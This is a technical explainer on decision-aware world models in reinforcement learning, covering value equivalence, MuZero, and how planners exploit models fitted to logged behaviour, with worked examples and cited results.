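# How decision-aware world models stop being valid when a planner optimises against them

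## Models fitted for decisions, and the terms needed to discuss them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. In its model-based form, a program first fits a model of its surroundings that predicts what follows when it takes a given action in a given situation, and then searches the model for a good way to act. Most such models are trained to predict the next situation as accurately as possible. Designers train a decision-aware model to be accurate only about the quantities that matter for choosing an action, chiefly expected future reward, and let it be wrong about the rest. The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019 and which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules.

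Suppose an engineer fits a decision-aware model to a record of past behaviour, and the model correctly predicts how much reward that behaviour earns. Any better behaviour must differ from the recorded behaviour, so a planner searching for it would be using the model on behaviour the engineer hasn't checked. Whether the planner can rely on the model there depends on what the fit guarantees, and explaining that requires some definitions, most of them standard.

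### States, policies and logs

Suppose a machine can be running, jammed or overheated. Each hour the operator chooses setting *a* or setting *b*, and earns 1 if the machine is running at the end of the hour. If the machine is running, setting *a* keeps it running with probability 0.6 and jams it with probability 0.4. Setting *b* keeps it running with probability 0.4, jams it with probability 0.2 and overheats it with probability 0.4. A jammed or overheated machine is always running again an hour later, whatever the setting. The numbers come from a worked example in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020), where the states are called $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$.

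This is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, rewards $r(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A transition model, or world model, is an estimate $\tilde p$ of the transition probabilities. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

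$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing *b* is worth 6.10 from the running state and always choosing *a* is worth 7.06.

One way to get such numbers is to apply the policy's Bellman operator over and over. It takes any guess $v$ at the value function and returns reward plus discounted expected next value:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

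If the initial guess for the always-*b* policy is zero everywhere, the first update gives 0.4 for running and 1 for each stoppage, the second gives 1.08 and 1.36, and the values eventually settle at 6.10 and 6.49. Any other starting guess leads to the same final values.

A planner is any procedure that takes a model and outputs a policy with a high predicted return. It may compute values for every state and pick the best action in each, follow a gradient, or search a tree of possible futures. It uses only the model, so if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, the planner's Bellman updates use those wrong probabilities.

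The data usually come as a log of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that chose those actions is the logged policy (papers usually write "behaviour policy"), and it may be a mixture of several policies. In offline reinforcement learning, the log is the only data available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an analyst who cannot change the assignments that produced the log but still wants a decision rule with high value.

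Whether a log can support a given policy depends on where that policy goes. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy's discounted occupancy measure as its statistical "footprint":

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 P_2(s,a)+\dots\right],$$

where $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, under the policy, step $t$ finds the process in state $s$ with action $a$ chosen.

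Coverage is how well the data represent that footprint. If the operator has only ever used *b*, the log covers the always-*b* policy completely. When the always-*a* policy starts from the running state, 74% of its footprint is on a single pair, running with setting *a*, which never appears in the log.

### Two ways to fit a model

The usual way to fit a transition model is maximum likelihood. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the next states that occurred. With unlimited data this amounts to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

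$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\tilde p(\cdot|s,a)\big)\right].$$

Every feature of the next state counts here, whether or not it has any bearing on reward. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this "an overkill". Their alternative scores a model by the error it causes in the expected value of the next state:

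$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p(\cdot|s,a)}[v(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}[v(s')]\;\right|,$$

squared and averaged over the states and actions in the data. If it is zero at some state and action, a Bellman update there comes out the same whether one uses the model or the real environment, provided the reward is right.

However, nobody knows $v$ before planning. The 2017 paper therefore takes the worst case over a class of value functions that the planner might use. This gives a min-max problem that is hard to solve unless the class has a convenient form, such as linear functions. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) replaces the worst case with the planner's current estimate of $v$. It fits the model to that estimate, does one round of value updates with the model, refits the model to the new estimate, and repeats.

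The two kinds of loss are related. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees a small value error, because

$$\sup_{v\in\mathcal{F}}\left|\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[v]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)}\;\sup_{v\in\mathcal{F}}\|v\|_\infty ,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of value functions. So a really good maximum-likelihood model is also a good model for planning. The bound can be very loose, though. Farahmand gives the extreme case: if every function in the class is constant, the left side is zero for any model whatever, however large the divergence on the right. How much the value-aware loss forgives depends on the class. For functions that change no faster than distance does (1-Lipschitz functions), Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that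 the worst-case loss is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move the probability of one distribution into the shape of the other.

The choice between the two losses matters when limited data or a restricted model form forces the model to get something wrong. Otherwise it would matter little, since the true model minimises both. For example, a model of the machine might have one adjustable number $\theta$ for each setting and have to give the running state's successors the probabilities $(1-\theta)/2$, $\theta$ and $(1-\theta)/2$. That form can fit setting *b* exactly but cannot fit setting *a*. The planner uses the true reward, which is 1 for arriving in the running state, and computes expected rewards from the model's probabilities.

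| | Setting *a*: running / jammed / overheated | Setting *b*: running / jammed / overheated | Value of always *a* | Value of always *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True machine | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 7.06 | 6.10 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 5.71 | 6.10 |
| Value-aware | 0.5 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 6.55 | 6.10 |

Maximum likelihood gets the chance of a jam exactly right but misestimates the chance of staying in the running state, so the planner picks *b*, the worse setting. For the value-aware fit, Grimm and colleagues used the function that is 1 for running and 0 for both stoppages, which is enough because the two stoppages have the same value under every policy. The planner then picks *a*. The value-aware model forecasts poorly. Under setting *a*, it predicts overheating half the time, though this never happens, and it rules out jams,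 which occur four times in ten, so its likelihood loss is infinite. It still leads to the right decision because the two states it confuses have equal value.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions of the state. A model $\tilde m$, consisting of rewards and transition probabilities, is value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if and only if

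$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator computed with the model. The definition is always relative to the two sets, and the larger they are, the fewer models satisfy it. To train towards it, one adds up the differences $\|\mathcal{T}_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\|$ over both sets and minimises the total. The same paper proves that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

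Their experiments used three small problems. In four rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 68 cells towards a rewarding corner and slips in another direction one time in ten. In catch, which has 250 states, it slides a paddle under a falling ball. In cart-pole it balances a pole on a cart, and five continuous numbers describe the state. For each problem they gathered a million transitions with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, fitted one model of each kind, planned in it, and ran the resulting policy in the real environment. (In cart-pole the model outputs a single next state, so squared prediction error stood in for likelihood.)

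The experiments on the two grid problems limited model capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrices. In a model of rank $k$, every forecast is a mixture of the same $k$ distributions over next states. The cart-pole models were neural networks with a similar restriction on their weights. For $\mathcal{V}$, the experiments used either the true value functions of randomly drawn policies or functions that the agent's own value estimator could represent. With true value functions, the value-equivalent models produced better policies than maximum likelihood in every setting the main text reports, and the gap was largest at the lowest ranks. With functions the estimator could represent, the value-equivalent models also mostly did better, including in cart-pole.

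This is good but fairly narrow evidence about capacity. A million random transitions in four rooms is roughly 3,700 for each state-action pair, so at least in that problem the learner had ample data about every action. The models were also fitted for all policies at once. This requires only one policy per action, which always chooses that action, because any other policy is a state-by-state mixture of these policies and its Bellman updates mix theirs in the same proportions.

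The engineer starts from a different position, which a later definition describes exactly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give the right value function for each policy in a set $\Pi$ of policies: $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$ for all $\pi\in\Pi$. A model that correctly predicts the logged policy's returns from every state is properly value equivalent when $\Pi$ contains only that policy.

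### MuZero

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applies these ideas in a large working system. It uses three neural networks, trained together. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far (in Atari, the last 32 frames and actions) into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a value estimate $v$ and a policy $\mathbf{p}$, which gives a probability for each action. Training does not require the hidden state to match the real state, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen.

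The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences by one node per simulation. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and, at every node it passes, takes the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of times they took it. $P$ is the policy prior, the probability that $f$ gave to the action. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as visits to the action accumulate. It is proportional to the prior, so an action with a low prior gets few simulations unless its $Q$ is high. The constants are $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19652$, which keep the large bracket between 1.25 and about 1.29 in a search of 800 simulations. When a simulation reaches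 the edge of the tree, it calls $g$ and $f$ once each, adds a node, and passes the predicted rewards and the new value estimate back up the path to update the averages.

MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then sampled the move it played according to the visit counts at the root. It checked which moves were legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relied on the prior to rule out illegal moves, since the network soon learned to give almost no probability to actions that never occurred in its training games.

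For training, the program takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes its first position, and rolls the model forward $K=5$ steps along the actions that the player really took. The loss compares three predictions with their targets at each step:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell_r(r_k,\,u_{t+k})+\ell_v(v_k,\,z_{t+k})+\ell_p(\mathbf{p}_k,\,\pi_{t+k})\right]+c\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Here $r_k$, $v_k$ and $\mathbf{p}_k$ are the model's predictions after $k$ steps from position $t$, each $\ell$ measures the gap between a prediction and its target, and the last term discourages large network weights $\theta$.

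The reward target $u$ is the observed reward, and the policy target $\pi$ is the distribution of visits from the search at that move. In board games the value target $z$ is the final result. In Atari it is ten steps of observed reward plus the search's own value estimate $\nu$ for the position after them:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n},\qquad n=10 .$$

The loss has no term for predicting the next observation. Grimm and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that, under mild assumptions, minimising this loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

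Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, place MuZero's value term and Farahmand's iterative loss in one family of losses with two settings: how many steps the model rolls forward, and how many steps of real reward go into the target. Farahmand's loss uses no real reward steps, MuZero's uses one or more, and the TD-MPC agents for continuous control use exactly one. They also found that when the model is stochastic and the loss is computed from a single sample of its predictions, the loss gains an extra term equal to the variance of the value under the model, which favours models with too little spread. For Farahmand's loss, this term can be removed by drawing several samples per step and subtracting an estimate of the variance. MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic, and the paper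 proves that a deterministic model is enough to get one-step value updates right even in a stochastic environment.

MuZero's log changes during training. The latest version of the network keeps playing, and for board games a buffer stores the most recent million games, so the logged policy is a changing mixture of recent versions of the program. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that learns more from each game. It reruns the search from stored positions with the newest network and uses the result as the policy target in 80% of training updates. It also uses fresher value targets. The moves and rewards in the stored games stay the same.

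## What a value-equivalent model leaves undetermined when the policy changes

MuZero's stored games contain only moves that some version of the program chose to play, and every log is similarly limited to the actions taken while it was recorded. A model can be perfectly value-equivalent on a log and still have wrong transition probabilities. How wrong they can be depends on the policies and functions used to fit the model.

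### Counting the models that fit

Let $\mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ be the set of models that are value equivalent to the environment for the policies in $\Pi$ and the functions in $\mathcal{V}$. The set shrinks as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. If the model class contains the true model, that model is always in the set, and Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is the only one left when $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function.

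Some additions don't shrink the set, because the fit already covers them. This is Proposition 1 of the paper:

$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\mathcal{M}\big(\text{p-span}(\Pi)\cap\Pi_{\text{all}},\;\text{span}(\mathcal{V})\big).$$

Here $\text{span}(\mathcal{V})$ contains every weighted sum of the functions in $\mathcal{V}$. The pointwise span, p-span, contains weighted sums of policies, with weights that may differ from state to state. Intersecting it with $\Pi_{\text{all}}$, the set of all policies, keeps only the sums that give valid action probabilities. The result holds because, if the reward is correct, a Bellman update is linear in both the action probabilities and the next-state values.

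The weights may be negative, so the proposition also covers policies that are not mixtures of the original ones. Suppose one operator of a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between settings *a* and *b*, and another chooses *a* 60% of the time. Always choosing *a* is five times the 60% policy minus four times the coin-toss policy. A model that is exact for both operators is therefore exact for always choosing *a*, even though neither operator behaved that way. But real fits are never exact, and errors of up to $\varepsilon$ for each operator can produce an error of up to $9\varepsilon$ for the always-*a* policy.

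Proposition 2 measures how much freedom remains. It takes the rewards as known and counts the dimension of the set, meaning the number of transition probabilities that can still vary independently. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them obtainable from the others by the combinations above, the dimension is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. The proof treats the transition table as an arbitrary table of real numbers and ignores the fact that each row must sum to one, so the bound is a little too high. A direct count is easy enough. Take 10 states and 4 actions, and let every true transition probability be above zero. Each of the 40 state-action pairs has ten next-state probabilities that sum to one, so nine of them are free, which makes 360 free dimensions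 before any fitting.

| What the model matches exactly | Constraints per state | Dimensions left | Bound from Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 360 | 400 |
| One logged policy, with its own value function only | 1 | 350 | 390 |
| One logged policy, with every function | 9 | 270 | 300 |
| Every action, with one value function | 4 | 320 | 360 |
| Every action, with every function | 36 | 0 | 0 |

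Matching one logged policy on every function fixes the average of the four next-state distributions in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. That fixes nine numbers per state, or 90 of the 360 dimensions, and leaves 270 free. Matching every action on a single non-constant value function fixes one number for each state-action pair, which leaves 320 free. Requiring only that the model correctly predict the logged policy's returns removes just 10 dimensions.

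These counts are for unlimited data, so a longer log of the same kind would not reduce them. They also depend on the true probabilities being above zero. If an action is certain to reach the one state with the highest value, a single value function is enough to determine the action's next-state distribution, because any other distribution would have a lower average value.

A free dimension is harmless if no policy the planner considers uses it. For example, the value-aware model of the machine wrongly replaced jams with overheating but still led to the right setting. Other free dimensions do harm the planner, as small examples can show.

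### Errors that cancel in the average

Suppose an episode consists of one action, which either succeeds, for a reward of 10, or fails, for a reward of 0. The true chance of success is 0.6 for action *a* and 0.2 for action *b*. The logged policy chooses each action half the time, so it succeeds 40% of the time and has a value of 4. A model that puts the chance of success at 0.1 for *a* and 0.7 for *b* also gives this policy a value of 4. The model is value equivalent for that policy with respect to every function, because it gets the policy's overall chance of success right.

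A planner using this model chooses *b*, with a predicted return of 7, and gets 2. Choosing *a* would have paid 6. Even the coin toss paid 4, so the operator would have done better not to plan at all. (A pessimistic planner, judging each policy by the worst model consistent with that average, would keep the coin toss.)

The condition for such an error to go unnoticed is that the errors cancel under the logged policy. If $e(s,a)$ is the model's error in the value of action $a$ in state $s$, then

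$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,e(s,a)=0 .$$

With two actions, this means $e(s,b)=-\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}\,e(s,a)$, so the less often the logged policy takes an action, the larger the model's error on that action can be. If the logged policy chose *a* nine times in ten, the policy would be worth 5.6, and a model with success chances of 0.55 for *a* and 0.65 for *b* would match that value. It would undervalue *a* by only 0.5 but overvalue *b* by 4.5, and a planner would again choose *b*.

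The remedy is to condition the loss on the action, comparing the prediction for *a* with what followed *a*, and the prediction for *b* with what followed *b*. In the coin-toss log, *a* succeeds 60% of the time but the model predicts 10%, so the loss is large and training corrects the model. Farahmand's losses and MuZero's both work this way. The Predictron, an earlier value-predicting model from DeepMind, has no actions, which Grimm and colleagues treat as equivalent to having a single policy in $\Pi$. That is enough to forecast returns, but planning requires comparing actions.

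Conditioning on the action removes the fault in states where the log has data for both actions. If the logged policy never chose *b* in some state, the log has no outcome to compare the prediction with, and the prediction depends on how the network generalises from other states and actions.

Even plentiful data on both actions may not show what each action causes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that a log identifies the effect of an action only if nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If the machine's operator switches to *a* whenever the motor sounds rough, and nobody logs the sound, the log will show more jams after *a* than *a* causes. Many recent robot models learn from videos of people, where a second model has to infer the actions from the images. Yu and colleagues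 say that such data generally don't identify the effect of an action.

### Errors between states of equal value

Even with good data on every action, the model can have another kind of error, which matters once the values themselves change. Suppose states *x* and *y* are each worth 5 under the logged policy. From an earlier state, action *a* leads to *x* with probability 0.8 and otherwise to *y*, while *b* leads to *x* with probability 0.1 and otherwise to *y*. The model instead gives the probabilities of reaching *x* as 0.2 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*. Since *x* and *y* are worth the same, it still predicts the right value, 5, for both actions. Its loss on the current value function is therefore zero, and more data on *a* and *b* will not change that.

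Now suppose the planner finds a better action at *x*, which raises the true value of *x* to 9. Ignoring discounting, *b* is then worth $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 5=8.6$ in the model and *a* only 5.8, so the planner chooses *b*. The true value of *b* is $0.1\times 9+0.9\times 5=5.4$, while that of *a* is 8.2. The model's values were exact for every action until the policy improved, and a correct improvement in one state led the planner to choose the worse action in another.

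For a model that was exact on the old value function, with the right rewards, the error after the change is

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big)\big(v_{\text{new}}(s')-v_{\text{old}}(s')\big).$$

For *b* this is $0.8\times 4=3.2$, the gap between 8.6 and 5.4. Even a tiny improvement $\delta$ in *x* would have made the planner prefer *b*, but it would have lost only $0.7\,\delta$, because the loss grows in proportion to the change in values.

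The machine's model did not have this problem because its two stoppages have the same value under every policy, whereas states *x* and *y* had the same value only under the logged policy.

Where do the wrong probabilities come from in the first place? Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give an exact answer for a closely related problem. Their method, P-learning, takes an agent's action values as fixed and fits a transition model to them. The agent may have learned values for several reward functions, which they call goals. For each state and action, the fit is a linear system $MP=Q$. The vector $P$ holds the next-state probabilities and $Q$ holds the action's value under each goal. The matrix $M$ has one row per goal, giving the value of arriving in each state. Starting from an initial guess $P_0$, gradient descent converges to

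$$P_\infty=M^{+}Q+(I-M^{+}M)P_0 ,$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$ and $I$ the identity matrix. The second term is whatever part of the initial guess the values cannot correct. In the example, $M$ is the single row $(5,5)$ and $Q$ is 5. Any pair of probabilities that sums to one already solves the system, so the model stays exactly where it started.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a stochastic environment with finitely many states, as many goals as states are enough to determine the transition probabilities for almost every choice of reward functions. (One fewer is also enough because the probabilities sum to one, which agrees with the nine constraints per action in the table.) If the environment is deterministic and the learner knows this, a single goal is almost always enough, because the learner only has to find the state whose value matches. The exception is when two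 states have exactly equal value. Adding policies cannot always make up for having too few goals. For any number of states from four upwards, the same paper constructs environments where the transition probabilities remain undetermined with one reward function, even if the learner knows the action values of every policy at every discount factor.

Trained agents did better than these conditions would suggest. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, an agent trained to reach four target positions yielded an accurate transition model. Policies planned in that model were close to optimal on new tasks, including one that required particular joint velocities, although none of the training rewards depended on velocity. This is good evidence that the parts of a model left undetermined by training often end up close to correct. However, four goals constrain a model more than a single reward function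 does, and the agent practised in the environment instead of learning from data someone else had logged. MuZero's model also has to match more than one function, because it predicts move probabilities and a distribution over values. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues compared five such systems and suggested that these additional predictions might explain MuZero's stronger results.

A later paper puts a limit on the damage. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, let a model's $k$-step Bellman updates be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, for every policy and for every function in $\mathcal{V}$. If $\tilde\pi$ is an optimal policy in the model and $v^*$ is the best achievable value function, then the loss in any state is at most

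$$\|v^*-v_{\tilde\pi}\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma^k}\,\min_{c\ge 1}\big(c\,\varepsilon+2\gamma^k\beta_c\big).$$

$\beta_c$ is the largest distance between any policy's true value function and the nearest function that the fit covers. The fit covers weighted sums of functions in $\mathcal{V}$, where the weights sum to one and their absolute values add up to at most $c$. A larger $c$ covers more functions but multiplies the fitting error.

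This is a loose worst-case bound. For an exact fit with $\gamma=0.9$ and values that may move by 4, as they did at *x*, the bound with one-step updates is 144, though the actual loss in the example was 2.8. A model that matched twenty-step updates for every policy would have a bound of about 2.2, because after twenty steps of correctly predicted reward the final value function has little effect. This smaller bound depends heavily on the match holding for every policy, since the theorem accounts for value functions missing from the fit but not for actions missing from the log.

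Adding functions can also make planning worse. When Grimm and colleagues fitted low-rank models of the four-rooms grid to random functions, some of the smallest models planned better with few functions than with many. A small model fitted to more functions matches each of them less well.

### States the log never reached

In both examples, the planner visits only states that the log covers. A new policy can also reach states outside the log, where the model's predictions may be wrong even if they matched the logged data perfectly.

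*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) isolates this case with models that are short computer programs. A cart on a track earns a small reward at the far left and a larger one at the far right, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The model omits the wall and is otherwise exact. If a random test run touches the wall with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. At the most distant wall position in the study, $r$ was 0.0024, so a hundred runs would all miss the wall 79% of the time, and a thousand runs would all miss it 9% of the time.

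A planner with the true model goes left and takes the small reward. With the model that lacked the wall, the planner went right in every episode, got stuck there, and lost essentially all of the attainable return. This model reproduces every recorded transition exactly, so it gives the right Bellman update for any function at every recorded state and action, and no decision-aware loss would have exposed the missing wall. Aguilar Martín also worked out the region where the acceptance test could provably detect an error of this size, and only 1.9% of the planner's queries to this model fell within it.

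The study then had language models write the programs from recorded transitions. When the record included contact with the obstacle, OpenAI's GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the two one-dimensional problems, so almost all of the difficulty there was in recording the right states. With a two-dimensional obstacle, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule, so recording the right states isn't always enough.

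Evaluations of learned robot policies err in the same direction. *WorldGym* (2025) used a video-generating world model to estimate how well robot policies perform in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On one group of tasks, the estimate for OpenVLA, a policy that had supplied part of the model's training data, was close to the true value. When the experimenters added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, the model significantly overestimated the policy's success. *RoboFQE* (2026), which estimates a policy's value directly from logged data without a world model, similarly gave a positive value to a random policy that never succeeds, because the data contained none of that policy's actions.

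The two studies differ on whether the policies stayed in the correct order. The noisy versions of OpenVLA did, but the random policy landed among the trained ones and disrupted their ranking. The difference probably depends on distance from the data, since adding more noise to one policy moves it away gradually, while a random policy starts far away. Neither study included a search for a policy that the model would overrate, which is what a planner does.

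### What would be enough for planning

Under proper value equivalence, defined in 2021, a model need only give the right value function for each policy in $\Pi$. Grimm and colleagues proved that if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then an optimal policy in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. This holds because a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy also ranks them correctly, so the best one in the model is also the best in the environment.

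A value-equivalent model can still be wrong about anything that has no effect on value, such as the background of an image. In four rooms, one of the models from the 2021 paper included diagonal moves, which the real environment forbids, but its errors cancelled out, so every policy kept its correct value. A value-equivalent model can even assign the wrong values to policies that randomise between actions, and planning with it remains safe because a planner never needs to randomise.

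However, this condition is hard to meet. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, a little over a million. Leaving out even one voids the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one, and its value under the model could be anything.

Matching the returns of one logged policy falls far short of this. By Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper, it is equivalent to matching that policy's Bellman update on its own value function, which is the row of the table with 350 dimensions left. If the policy never took some action in a state it could reach, no use of the log can reveal what that action does there. Two environments that differ only in that action's effect would produce statistically identical logs, but their best policies might differ. The log does determine the transition probabilities if the policy tries every action in every state often enough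 and the log records everything relevant. Even then, a model learns those probabilities only if its loss compares outcomes action by action and over enough functions.

MuZero falls short of the condition too. The bound that connects its loss with proper value equivalence applies only to the policy that generated the data. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones with their value functions and adding a loss term for them, corrected for the fact that a different policy had chosen the actions. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this raised the median score, an improvement they call small but significant. But the stored policies don't include the one the planner will propose next.

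### Stating what a model is valid for

If a model is accurate only for certain policies and functions, its designers could say which ones. Yu and colleagues propose that they publish a "decision contract" with the model. The contract specifies the family of tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions, the horizon, and the model's intended use, such as comparing policies or optimising them. It also lists the outcomes used to judge the model, such as the positions of objects or whether the task succeeded. Under such a contract, the model in the coin-toss example would be valid only for evaluating the coin toss. The model that confused *x* and *y* would be valid for any first action, as long as the logged policy took over afterwards.

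To test a contract, the proposal calls for four groups of policies: those that generated the data, fixed reference policies of varying strength, policies that depart from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. For an optimised policy $\hat\pi$ the quantity to report is the exploitability gap,

$$\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat J$ is the return the model predicts and $J$ the return in the real environment. It is 5 in the coin-toss example and 3.2 in the example with *x* and *y*. In a survey of roughly forty recent works that use world models for robot decisions, Yu and colleagues found essentially none that reported it.

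The position paper that proposes these contracts offers no experiment to show that they improve results. Contracts would at least make it harder to pass off accuracy on logged behaviour as evidence about planning. The class of policies is the difficult entry in a contract for a planning model, because it has to include whatever policy the planner returns, and the designers can't test the model on that policy until the planner has found it.

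## When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

A planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return, so it can do well even when every prediction is wrong, as long as the predictions rank the policies correctly. If a model undervalues every policy by 3, the planner still picks the best one. "Model exploitation" usually means that a planner settles on behaviour its model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by how the model ranks policies.

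Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, averaged over starting states, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the return that the model predicts. The model is exploitable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

So $\pi$ is better, but the model ranks $\pi'$ higher. The maximum-likelihood model of the machine made this error when it rated the always-*b* policy above the always-*a* policy. The value-aware model undervalues *a* by half a point but still ranks the two policies correctly.

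This definition doesn't involve a planner, so a model can be exploitable even if nobody ever optimises against it. This affects what the theorems can establish.

### Why reversed pairs are hard to avoid

Suppose an episode consists of a single action in one of two equally likely situations, and success pays 10. In the first situation, action *a* succeeds 80% of the time and action *b* 20%. In the second, *a* succeeds 60% of the time and *b* 40%. A learned model has the second situation exactly right but puts the chances in the first at 70% and 30%. If a policy chooses *a* with probability $x$ in the first situation and $y$ in the second, then

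$$J=3+3x+y,\qquad \hat J=3.5+2x+y.$$

Action *a* is better in both situations under both formulas, so a planner using the model sets $x$ and $y$ to 1 and gets 7, the best possible return. The model is still exploitable. Tossing a coin in both situations returns 5.0 under both formulas. Changing $x$ from 0.5 to 0.3 and $y$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the predicted return to 5.1 but lowers the true return to 4.9.

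The gradient of a return gives the rate at which the return changes with each action probability. Here the true gradient is $(3,1)$ and the model's is $(2,1)$. Because these point in slightly different directions, some policy changes increase one return and decrease the other. No such change would exist if the gradients were positively proportional, like $(3,1)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$.

In longer problems the gradients vary from policy to policy, but the argument still holds. If the two gradients are not positively proportional at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies on either side of it form a reversed pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the gradients are positively proportional at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

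The proof uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the gradients of the true and predicted returns are parallel throughout one small region, they are therefore parallel for all policies. Any two policies with the same true return can be joined by a path along which the true return stays constant. The predicted return also stays constant along this path because the gradients are parallel. The predicted return is therefore a function of the true return, and it is increasing because the gradients point the same way.

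The resulting theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, a model has a reversed pair unless it ranks every policy correctly or one of the two returns is the same for all policies. The theorem therefore covers the set of all stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, and the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best. It also covers nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

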